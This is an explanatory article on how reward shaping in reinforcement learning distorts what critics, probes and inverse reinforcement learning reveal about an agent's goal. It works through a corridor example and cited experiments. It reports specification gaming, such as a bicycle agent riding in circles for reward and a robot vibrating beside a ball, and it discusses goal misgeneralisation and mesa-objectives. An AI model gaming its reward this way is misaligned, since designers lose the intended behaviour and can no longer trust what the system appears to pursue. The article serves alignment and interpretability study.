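# How reward shaping distorts what value functions, probes and inverse reinforcement learning say about an agent's goals

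## Rewards, values and three ways to read an agent's goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Reward shaping adds extra reward so that the agent learns its task faster. Researchers often try to infer a trained agent's goal from its estimates of future reward, the internal activity of its neural network, or its behaviour. The extra reward can affect all three, so an observer who does not allow for it may identify the wrong goal.

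### States, rewards and values

A small example illustrates most of the ideas. A corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with an exit beyond cell 4. The agent moves one cell left or right at each step, and a move left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run through the task). Every other move gives a reward of 0.

The *state*, s, is the cell the agent occupies, and the *action*, a, is the move it makes. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward*, r, is the number the agent receives after an action. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives k steps after the next one is multiplied by γᵏ. In the corridor, γ is 0.9.

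Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, gives the standard definitions of three quantities built from these parts. The *value function*, V, is the discounted future reward that an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, then follow the policy ]

The E stands for an average over whatever is random in the policy and the environment. Q is the same quantity for a state and an action together:

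Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take action a, then follow the policy ]

The *advantage* is the difference between them, or how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The best policy in the corridor is to move right everywhere, and we can compute its values by working backwards. In cell 4, moving right gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so V(4) = 1. In cell 3, moving right gives no reward and leads to cell 4, whose value is discounted by one step, so V(3) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, V(2) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and V(1) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Each step uses Bellman's equation, in which the optimal value of a state is the reward for the best action plus γ times the value of the next state.

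| Cell | V | Q, move right | Q, move left | Advantage of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | −0.073 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

These numbers depend on the agent's policy and the discount factor as well as the reward. If the agent chose its moves by tossing a coin, cell 4 would be worth about 0.71 and cell 1 about 0.27, even though the reward would be the same. With γ = 0, only a move right in cell 4 would have any value. With γ = 1, every move in every cell would have a value of 1, because the agent could always reach the exit later, and the values wouldn't help it choose between them. Murphy makes the same point with a similar row of cells.

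The scale of the numbers is arbitrary. If the exit gave a reward of 10, every value in the table would be ten times larger and the best policy would not change. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues from cases like this that a reward of 7 or a value of 4.3 means nothing on its own. On this account, such numbers get their meaning from the preferences they express, and two different functions can express the same preferences.

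Value measures reward still to come, so a high-value state need not be a goal. Cell 4 has the highest value in the corridor, but the agent earns its reward by moving from there to the exit, not by being in the cell. The exit has a value of 0 because the episode ends there and no reward remains. An observer who assumed that the state with the highest value was the goal would pick cell 4 and rank the exit, the actual goal, last.

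In environments much larger than a corridor, a neural network has to estimate the values. Many training methods split the agent into an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the value function. Training shifts the actor towards actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate. After each move, the algorithm adds the reward just received to γ times the critic's estimate for the new state, then shifts the critic's estimate for the old state slightly towards that sum. This correction doesn't distinguish the part of the reward that expresses the task from the part a designer added.

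Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, followed a critic's estimates through whole episodes of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond, and each pays 1 the first time the agent completes it. The estimates started high, dropped quickly as the agent collected achievements, and stayed near zero for most of the later part of the episode. To find the cause of the drop, the researchers swapped the inventories of early-game and late-game states and left everything else unchanged. In 89.1% of pairs, the late-game inventory lowered the estimate in both states. For this critic, a bag full of tools is mostly a sign that little reward is left, although a human observer would see it as a sign of success.

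### Why designers add reward

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero on almost every move. This hardly matters with four cells, because an agent moving at random soon reaches the exit. If the corridor had a thousand cells, the agent might never reach the exit, and without any reward it would have nothing to learn from. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that sparse rewards are often natural to write down but difficult to learn from.

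Designers therefore often add extra reward. The *task reward* expresses what the designer wants done. *Shaping reward* is the reward added to speed up learning, and the *training reward* is the total the agent receives. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits shaping with success in sparse-reward games as complex as Dota 2, a team battle game, but warns that an agent can learn to collect the added reward while doing worse at the task. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, write that well-designed shaping can speed up learning significantly, while naively formulated rewards can conflict with the desired behaviour.

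Added reward comes in several forms, and the form matters a great deal for what an observer can later infer.

*Potential-based shaping* uses a potential, Φ, a function that gives every state a number. The shaping reward for a move is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). If a designer gives each corridor cell a potential of one tenth of its number, a move from cell 2 to cell 3 earns 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.07, and the move back earns −0.12. The agent gets a hint about direction on every step, but it cannot gain reward overall by moving back and forth between the two cells. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

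An *auxiliary bonus* is reward for an event or a behaviour, such as novelty or survival, and usually does not have the potential-based form. Murphy's example is the exploration bonus, which is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in a given state and shrinks as it tries that action there more often. In the corridor, a designer might give the agent a reward of 0.1 for each cell it enters for the first time in an episode, whether or not it ever leaves the corridor.

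A *dense proxy* is a frequent reward for something correlated with the task, which designers use alongside or instead of a rare task reward. For example, an agent's task reward might be 1 when it reaches the situation described in a sentence and 0 otherwise. Murphy describes a denser substitute in which one network turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the sentence, and the reward is the similarity between the two lists. The agent now gets feedback at every step, but that feedback measures resemblance to the goal, which is not quite the same as reaching it.

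Real reward functions do not always divide this neatly. Crafter also adds 0.1 to the reward when the agent's health goes up and subtracts 0.1 when it goes down. This is close to potential-based shaping with health as the potential, but the discount factor is missing, and an agent that walks into lava ends the episode without a penalty. The comparison is an inference from the form of the reward, which Naderi and colleagues do not discuss in these terms.

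### Three readouts

A *readout* is the critic's output, a probe's output, or an inferred reward, used as a source of claims about an agent's goal. The three take different inputs and return different things, so they can go wrong in different ways.

The critic takes a state, or the agent's observation of it, and returns one number. A single number reveals little about what produced it, so researchers look at how it changes. Naderi and colleagues edited states to compare four versions of a scene, with and without a diamond nearby and with and without the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. The version with both had the highest value in 95.61% of cases, so the critic had evidently learned more than a link between diamonds and reward. An *attribution map* works on an unedited observation. It divides the critic's output among the parts of the image, or among the features in one of the network's layers,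 to show what raised the estimate and what lowered it. Both methods explain an estimate of future training reward, but they do not directly explain the action, which comes from the actor.

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. Researchers train it on many recorded activations, each labelled with the quantity's value. Its accuracy on new activations indicates how much information about the quantity they hold. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes and probed it for its own position, the location of the goal square and its next several moves. They recovered a coarse map of the maze, and the model's actions were broadly consistent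 with it. This consistency matters because a probe alone can find information that plays no part in choosing actions. For example, an agent might represent where a wall is without having any goal concerning walls.

The choice of labels also limits what a probe can show. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses earlier work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of models with sparse training signals from those of models with dense ones, and treated sparsity as the sign of goal-directedness. This label is awkward for an agent trained with shaping reward, because shaping adds frequent reward whether or not the agent's goal changes.

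*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, without examining its network. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The input is usually a set of recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions, together with knowledge of how actions change the state. The output is a function that assigns a reward to each state and action. One common approach describes states and actions by a list of features, such as speed or distance to the exit, and gives each feature a weight. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states that this approach aims to find weights such that an agent optimising the weighted sum would encounter the features as often, on average and with discounting, as the demonstrator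 did.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour "inherently ill-posed". An observer who watches the corridor agent walk from cell 1 to the exit could infer a reward of 1 for leaving, a reward of 10, or a penalty of 1 for every move until the agent is out. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every policy optimal. An algorithm that returns a single reward therefore relies on a further assumption to select it.

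### Four meanings of "the agent's goal"

People who disagree about an agent's goal are often using the word "goal" in different senses. It can mean the designer's objective (what the person who built the agent wanted) or the training reward. It can also mean the *behavioural objective*, the goal that the agent's actions appear to serve, especially in situations unlike its training. Finally, it can mean a goal represented inside the network, which the network uses to select actions.

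*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws closely related distinctions and illustrates them with a maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red, so reaching a door and reaching something red bring the same reward. If researchers then place the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may go to either. If it goes to the red objects, its behavioural objective is "reach red things", although the designer never intended that goal and the training reward was never given for redness as such. Agents in the video game CoinRun have made a comparable mistake about coins.

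Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioural objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. They distinguish it from the mesa-objective, a goal that a network explicitly uses in an internal search over possible actions or plans. Not every network runs such a search. A bottle cap has a trivial behavioural objective because it reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it has no internal goal. Whether a trained network is more like a planner or a bottle cap is an empirical question, and finding a behavioural objective that fits its behaviour well does not answer it.

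The designer's objective and the task reward can differ before anyone adds shaping, usually because the designer forgot something. They can also differ because some objectives can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the most recent step. Abel and Ho restate a theorem on this from earlier work by Abel and collaborators. In any finite environment of the standard kind, there is at least one way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no such reward can express.

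Because the four meanings can diverge, a readout can be right about one and wrong about another. In Crafter, for example, 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes that Naderi and colleagues recorded ended with the agent walking into lava. Just before the fatal step, the critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases, and the agent's food, water or energy was at two or below out of nine in 99.2%. The researchers' explanation is that little reward remained to collect, the agent would soon lose health, and lava ended the episode without a penalty. When they added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and succeeded much more often at the two hardest achievements.

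If that explanation is right, the critic's estimates were correct for the training reward, because continuing from those states did have a negative expected return. The same estimates are badly misleading as evidence of what the game's designers wanted, since the designers presumably did not want agents to avoid hunger by jumping into lava. Inverse reinforcement learning on the last few steps of each episode could be even more misleading, because it could infer a positive reward for lava, which was never part of the training reward. The experiment did not test shaping, and these readings of it are inferences, but it does show how much a small reward term, and the conditions under which it applies, can change both a critic and the agent's behaviour.

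Arghal and colleagues found a milder divergence. In some of their mazes they put a useless key, with no door for it to open. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It had not been asked to collect keys or offered anything for them. These figures are consistent with the model having a weak goal of collecting keys, or having the right goal and being easily distracted.

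Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude from such difficulties that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively at all. An observer can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse that runs towards cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. In the corridor, "reach the exit", "keep moving right" and "end the episode soon" all describe the same four moves. The objection is serious for anyone who hopes to identify an agent's single goal without a list of candidates. It is weaker when the question is whether a readout reflects the task reward or the shaping reward, because the designer specified both and can build situations in which they favour different actions.

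## What potential-based shaping does to value functions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential-based shaping always preserves the optimal policies, and that adding reward of any other form can change them in some environments. But potential-based shaping still shifts the value of every state by an amount the designer chose, and the shift can be large enough to give the least useful state the highest value.

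### Why the added reward cancels

Suppose an agent starts in state s₀, passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, and stops in s_N. At each step it receives the task reward plus γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Over the first three steps, the discounted total of the shaping reward is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). They cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). A sum that collapses in this way is called a telescoping sum. If the *return* is the discounted total of all the rewards in an episode, then after N steps:

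training return = task return − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N)

The last term disappears if the episode ends in s_N and that state has a potential of 0. It also disappears if the episode never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γᴺ shrinks towards 0 as N grows. In both cases the training return is the task return minus Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), because it is already in s₀ when it chooses its first action. A policy that earns the highest average task return from s₀ therefore also earns the highest average training return. The same argument works for any starting state, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

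Averaging over everything random in the policy and the environment gives the effect on each quantity. With a prime marking quantities computed from the training reward:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

A′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − V′(s) = A(s, a)

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, derive the three identities in this way and note that they hold for every policy. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides named *Policy invariance under reward transformations* after the original paper, derives the result for optimal policies by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of Bellman's equation. Klassen adds that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best one under the task reward also falls exactly 0.05 short under the training reward.

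Because of the minus sign, shaping lowers the values of states with high potentials, which designers give to states they consider good. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests thinking of the potential as credit assigned to a state, which any trajectory starting there loses. An agent that enters a high-potential state collects the credit on the way in, so less reward remains to be collected afterwards and the critic's estimate is lower.

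Shaping therefore changes a critic's estimates of V and Q, and it changes the difference between any two states' values by the difference in their potentials, but it doesn't affect comparisons between actions in the same state. Whether it affects a probe depends on the probe's labels. If researchers train the probe to predict the critic's output, or returns computed from the training reward, even a perfectly accurate probe will output V − Φ. Shaping doesn't change the labels if they are advantages or the agent's chosen actions.

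Potential-based shaping can leave a policy unchanged even when the policy isn't optimal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove this for two standard models of an agent that chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. In a Boltzmann-rational policy, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its advantage. A maximum causal entropy policy trades off reward against keeping its choices random. Shaping changes neither policy, so watching such an agent cannot reveal the potential.

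### Two potentials, one policy

The table shows two extreme choices of potential for the four-cell corridor with γ = 0.9. Both set the exit's potential to 0. The best policy is always to move right.

| Cell | V, task reward only | V′, if Φ equals V | V′, if Φ is −2 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere | Advantage of moving left, in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 | 2.729 | −0.073 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.154 |
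| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.19 |

When the potential equals the optimal values, every move to the right earns 0. In cell 3, for example, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. The exit also earns 0, because the task reward of 1 and the shaping reward of −1 cancel. Every move to the left earns a negative reward equal to the advantage in the last column. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) derives the general result that using the optimal values as the potential turns the training reward into the optimal advantage function. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise shows that the transformed reward is never positive.

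This potential is about the best a designer could give an agent, since the immediate reward identifies the right move and the agent doesn't need to plan. Parr (2024), in the university lecture *Shaping*, points out that with this potential, value iteration, which repeatedly applies Bellman's equation to all states, finishes in a single pass. But the critic outputs 0 in every cell, so an observer would find no sign of a goal in its output, even though the agent walks straight to the exit.

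Designers rarely know the optimal values in advance, but they often try to approximate them. In one of the original experiments, as Klassen describes it, an agent crossed a square grid and received a reward of −1 for each step. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and his co-authors estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and used either this estimate or half of it as the potential. They were interested in learning speed and did not examine the values as evidence of a goal. But the identities imply that, with the full estimate as the potential, an accurate critic would have learned the error in that estimate.

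In a harder version of the grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with the number of flags collected. Under the task reward, the value of a given position should be higher when the agent has more flags, because less of the route remains. A good potential removes most of that difference. Someone who searched the critic for evidence that the agent keeps track of its flags might therefore find very little, even though the task requires it.

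The last potential in the table is misleading in a different way, because it gives by far the highest value to cell 1, which the agent leaves at the first opportunity and never revisits. An observer who equated high value with a goal would wrongly conclude that the agent wants to be there. The value is high because leaving cell 1 now gives a reward of 2. Returning from cell 2 gives a reward of −1.8, which cancels out the reward for leaving again, since that comes one step later and is discounted to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent could also stay in cell 1 by bumping into the wall, which gives 0.2 each time. Doing that forever is worth 2, less than the 2.729 it gets by leaving.

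### Shaping and starting values

*Q-learning*, in its simplest form, keeps a table with one Q-value for each state and action. After each move, it adds the reward to γ times the highest Q-value in the new state, then shifts the entry for the previous state and action a fraction of the way towards that sum. The designer must choose the table's starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as a different choice of starting values.

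The proof compares two learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts from some table Q. The other never receives any shaping reward, but its starting table has Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Suppose that both make the same move from s to s′. The gap between the target and the old entry is:

With shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

With shifted starting values: r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

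Here "max" takes the highest value over the actions in s′. Φ(s′) is the same for all of those actions, so it comes out of the maximum and the two lines are equal. Both tables change by the same amount, so they still differ by exactly Φ(s) after this move and every later one. Because Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their Q-values behaves identically in the two learners. Such rules include always picking the best action and the usual ways of adding random exploration.

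In the corridor, let Φ be −2 in cell 1 again, and let each update move an entry halfway to its target. The shaped learner starts with zeros everywhere. The unshaped learner, which gets no shaping reward, starts with −2 for both actions in cell 1. When they first move right from cell 1, the shaped learner's entry for that move goes from 0 to 1 and the unshaped learner's goes from −2 to −1. After long training, the entries settle at 2.729 and 0.729. The two learners have made the same moves throughout, but only the unshaped learner's table contains the task's own values.

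The two methods are otherwise equivalent, but a shaping reward shifts the learned values permanently, while the effect of starting values disappears from every entry the learner updates often enough. This difference is important for an observer. Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values when the states are discrete, because this is simpler. It also makes the table easier to read, although entries for states the learner never visits keep whatever values the designer gave them.

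The equivalence is much less certain when values are not stored in a table. Wiewiora proved it for tables and left continuous states for future work. With a neural network, the designer has no simple way to set each state's starting value, and an update for one state changes the estimates for others. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) also calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict", because the two learners must receive the same sequence of experiences.

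In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) examine how starting Q-values and potentials interact. If all Q-values start at the same number, the first attempt at an action raises its Q-value only if the training reward for that move exceeds (1 − γ) times that number. So the same helpful hint can raise or lower a Q-value, depending on the starting number. In a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal values as the potential, the agent learned quickly when the Q-values started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the values start too low, trying a bad action can raise its Q-value above those of untried actions. If they start too high, the agent has to try every action first, possibly several times.

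Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This does not change the optimal policy or the designer's ranking of states, but it shifts the rewards to suit the starting values. In a second grid experiment, with a reward only at the goal, they combined three starting values with different shifts. Only the shift that matched the starting value led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

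The constant also shifts the critic's values, which become −1.271, −1.19, −1.1 and −1 if the potential is 2 in every corridor cell. The agent is at most four moves from the exit and will certainly reach it, so these negative values don't mean that it expects things to go badly. Interpreting the sign or size of a critic's output requires knowing the potential.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof requires the term γᴺΦ(s_N) to disappear, but in episodes that end, whether it does depends on the potential of the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns a task reward of 100, and its potential is 10. Entering the second earns no task reward, but its potential is 1,000. After shaping, the rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers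 the state with no task reward.

Even with only one exit, shaping can change the optimal policy if the agent can avoid leaving. Suppose the corridor cells have a potential of 0 and the exit has a potential of −2. Leaving then earns 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, while walking around inside earns 0, so the optimal policy is never to leave.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops. An earlier proposal, to set the *shaping reward* for the last move to 0, doesn't work because the same imbalance can arise from the potentials one step before the end. Grześ's rule also covers episodes that run out of time. A state in the middle of the grid gets a potential of 0 if time runs out there, but it can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through. An error in the final potential matters less in longer episodes. With γ = 0.99, discounting leaves 37% of the final potential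 after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

The discount factor in the shaping reward also has to match the one the agent uses in its updates, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) stresses. Parr remarks that in practice people sometimes leave it out. A little algebra shows what this does:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

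The part in square brackets is correct shaping and does no harm. The rest rewards every step that ends in a state with positive potential, and these rewards never cancel. If every cell in the corridor has a potential of 2 and the shaping term omits the discount, moves inside the corridor earn 0 and leaving earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent should stay forever. With the discount restored, each move inside earns −0.2. Staying forever is then worth −2 and leaving from cell 4 is worth −1, so the agent leaves. By the same algebra, Crafter's reward for changes in health, which also lacks the discount, includes a small reward for being healthy.

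Some mismatches are deliberate. Schulman and colleagues' method for estimating advantages uses the critic's estimate as a potential, then discounts the shaped rewards more steeply than the potential does. This makes the advantage estimates less noisy, but biased when the critic is inaccurate.

The telescoping argument can still work when the potential changes during training, but the shaping reward has to be γΦₜ₊₁(next state) − Φₜ(current state), where Φₜ is the potential at time t. The potential added at each step then cancels with the one subtracted at the next. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this form preserves optimal policies. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of course notes, has a related theorem for tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which every time step can have its own potential as long as the designer also adjusts the cost at the last step.

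Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on the 2012 result in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They show a small vision language model pairs of images, ask it which image is closer to the goal, and train a potential on its answers. The potential is 0 in final states and below 0.9 elsewhere, so reaching the goal, which has a task reward of 1, still gives a positive total reward. Whenever the potential changes, they recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experiences. The amount to add back to the critic's values therefore depends on when the critic is read, and a critic that lags behind these changes may mix several versions of the potential.

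A related method, dynamic potential-based advice, turned out to have a flaw. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed it in 2015 so that an adviser could reward any behaviour without having to devise a potential. The method learns a potential from the advice, and this potential depends on the action as well as the state. Once the potential has settled, the shaping reward equals the advice. Because Φ(s, a) differs between actions, Q′ = Q − Φ(s, a) no longer ranks actions as Q does, so the agent has to add the potential back before it chooses. The 2015 paper held that the agent should add back the *initial* potential, which was 0, and could therefore skip this step.

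Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake by recalculating the sum of the shaping rewards. For an agent choosing an action at time t, the sum leaves the potential at time t, not the one at time 0. They tested this in a two-by-two grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. With the original method, the agent did not learn the optimal policy, even with more exploration. It learned the optimal policy when it added back the current potential. When the advice was good, however, the agent learned more slowly with the corrected method than with no shaping. Behboudian and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the reward unchanged and having the agent learn a separate value function from the advice. This function influences the agent's choices early in training, and its influence then fades out. As a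 side effect, the main Q-values contain only task reward.

### From optimal policies to trained networks

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem is only about optimal policies, not about how an agent learns. Skalse and colleagues caution that practical algorithms may not reach an optimal policy.

Actor-critic methods often use the critic's temporal-difference error to train the actor as well. If the critic has learned V − Φ exactly, the potentials in its estimates for the old and new states cancel the shaping reward, and the actor receives the same training signal as it would without shaping. Early in training, the critic has not learned this, so some or all of the shaping reward reaches the actor. This can speed up learning, but it also means that two agents with the same optimal policy are trained on different signals until their critics are accurate. They explore different states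 and may stop improving at different points.

Müller and Kudenko's 2025 experiments give direct evidence that the difference can be large. They trained deep Q-networks, which replace the table in Q-learning with a neural network, to balance a pole on a moving cart. The potential was higher the more upright the pole was, and they added various constants to it. In theory, the constant does not affect the optimal policy. The agents learned faster than without shaping when the constant shifted the shaping rewards downwards or left them unchanged, but their performance stayed close to zero when it shifted the rewards upwards. In a second task, in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, only two of the shifts produced agents that solved the task reliably.

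The failures with the pole probably come from the shaping reward at the end of the episode. With γ = 0.99, raising the shaping reward by 1 on every step before the last means lowering the potential by 100, so dropping the pole earns about 100 extra at once. Keeping it up forever earns an extra 1 per step, which also comes to a discounted total of 100. The two cancel for an agent that estimates long-run returns accurately, but a half-trained network does not yet do so.

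Something similar happened in a version of their grid that penalized the agent by 1 per step. In some runs, the agent got stuck returning to a cell where the time limit had ended an earlier episode. The researchers expect such agents to find the goal eventually with unlimited training. Until then, an observer would see them heading for a cell that has nothing to do with the task.

These experiments measured only performance, so whether shaping changes a network's internal features can only be inferred. There is some reason to expect that it does. In the corridor with Φ = V, a critic that always outputs 0 is perfectly accurate, so it needs no information about the distance to the exit. Without shaping, the critic has to represent that distance in some form, and with −2 in cell 1 it mainly has to recognise cell 1. If the actor and critic share layers, as they often do, probes for distance could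 give different results in these three agents, even though all of them walk to the right. The theorem also guarantees only that the whole set of optimal policies is preserved, and does not determine which one an agent learns. Where two routes are equally short, shaping may make the agent more likely to learn one of them.

### Does a shaped agent have the same goal?

In Abel and Ho's terms, potential-based shaping changes the syntax of a goal, meaning the way it is written down, but not its semantics, which they identify with optimal behaviour. Their example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also tries to beat the previous day's time. If only improvements count, the runner's best plan is to slow down and speed up again repeatedly. If getting slower counts against the runner as much as getting faster counts in favour, the gains and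 losses cancel out, and the best plan depends only on the marathon goal.

A more cautious answer would distinguish a trained agent from the reward it was trained on. Two rewards can express the same goal in Abel and Ho's sense, yet training on one can produce a network that balances a pole while training on the other produces a network that drops it. Even agents that behave identically in training may have learned different features, and might then act differently in situations that training did not cover.

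Both answers can be correct, because they use the word "goal" differently. The proof shows that Abel and Ho's answer is correct for the goal the reward specifies. Their answer extends to an agent's behavioural objective only if training has brought the agent close to an optimal policy, and only in situations where someone has checked this. The theorem does not cover goals represented inside the network. One could test the corridor agent whose critic outputs 2.729 in cell 1 by starting it in cell 2. If it had learned only to get out of cell 1, that would not lead it on to the exit.

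## When added reward changes the goal itself

Auxiliary bonuses and dense proxies usually lack the potential-based form, so they don't cancel out when the agent returns to an earlier state. Like potential-based shaping, they can distort a critic, but they can also change the optimal policy. The critic may then be entirely accurate about an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal.

### Why no other form is safe everywhere

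A short argument shows why any other form changes the optimal policy in at least some environment, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved. Take an environment where the agent can choose its next state freely and the task reward is zero everywhere, so that every policy is optimal. If an added reward F is to preserve this, all policies must have the same training value from any given state s. Call this value U(s). Whichever move the agent makes, it receives F and carries on from the next state s′, so U(s) = F + γU(s′). Rearranging gives:

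F = U(s) − γU(s′)

This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −U. Any other F gives some policies a higher return than others, although they all earn the same task reward. If the designer then adds a tiny task reward that favours one of the lower-return policies, the agent will still prefer a policy that is worse at the task.

Designers usually know something about the environment, for example that an agent can't jump across a grid. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that knowing which moves are possible does not make forms of shaping other than potential-based shaping safe. Their result assumes that wherever the agent could reach either of two states next, it might be able to choose between them. They compare potential-based shaping to a conservative force in physics, which does the same work along every path between two points.

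Another form of reward may still do no harm in a particular environment. But the form alone can't guarantee this, so the designer has to check.

### Rewards for going round in circles

Parr explains the theorem in terms of loops. Undiscounted potential-based shaping adds up to zero around any loop. If a different kind of bonus adds up to more than the reward the agent loses by going around the loop, the agent can repeat the loop indefinitely and gain the difference each time.

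In an example from Klassen, a bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each move costs 1, and reaching the goal beyond the last position earns 100. The designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still costs 1, so rolling forward and back earns 1 in total. An agent that doesn't discount future reward can repeat this loop until it has earned more than the goal is worth. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away from the goal, the loop costs 2, as it did originally.

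The example simplifies a real case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from ..." (quoted in Klassen). The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and losing nothing on the rest. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled the starting point, though later accounts often describe it as circling the goal.

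*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes another case from the same period, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

### The corridor with a bonus

In the corridor, a bonus can affect the critic and the goal separately. Suppose the agent gets a bonus b each time it enters cell 3, from either side. The exit still gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9.

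An agent in cell 4 can leave and earn 1, or it can pace between cells 4 and 3, collecting b on every second move. Pacing forever is worth b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b/0.19, so leaving is better if b is below 0.19 and pacing is better if b is above it. The table gives the values under the best policy in each case.

| Cell | No bonus | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.819 | 0.947 |
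| 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.053 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.947 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.053 |
| Best behaviour | Leave | Leave | Pace forever |

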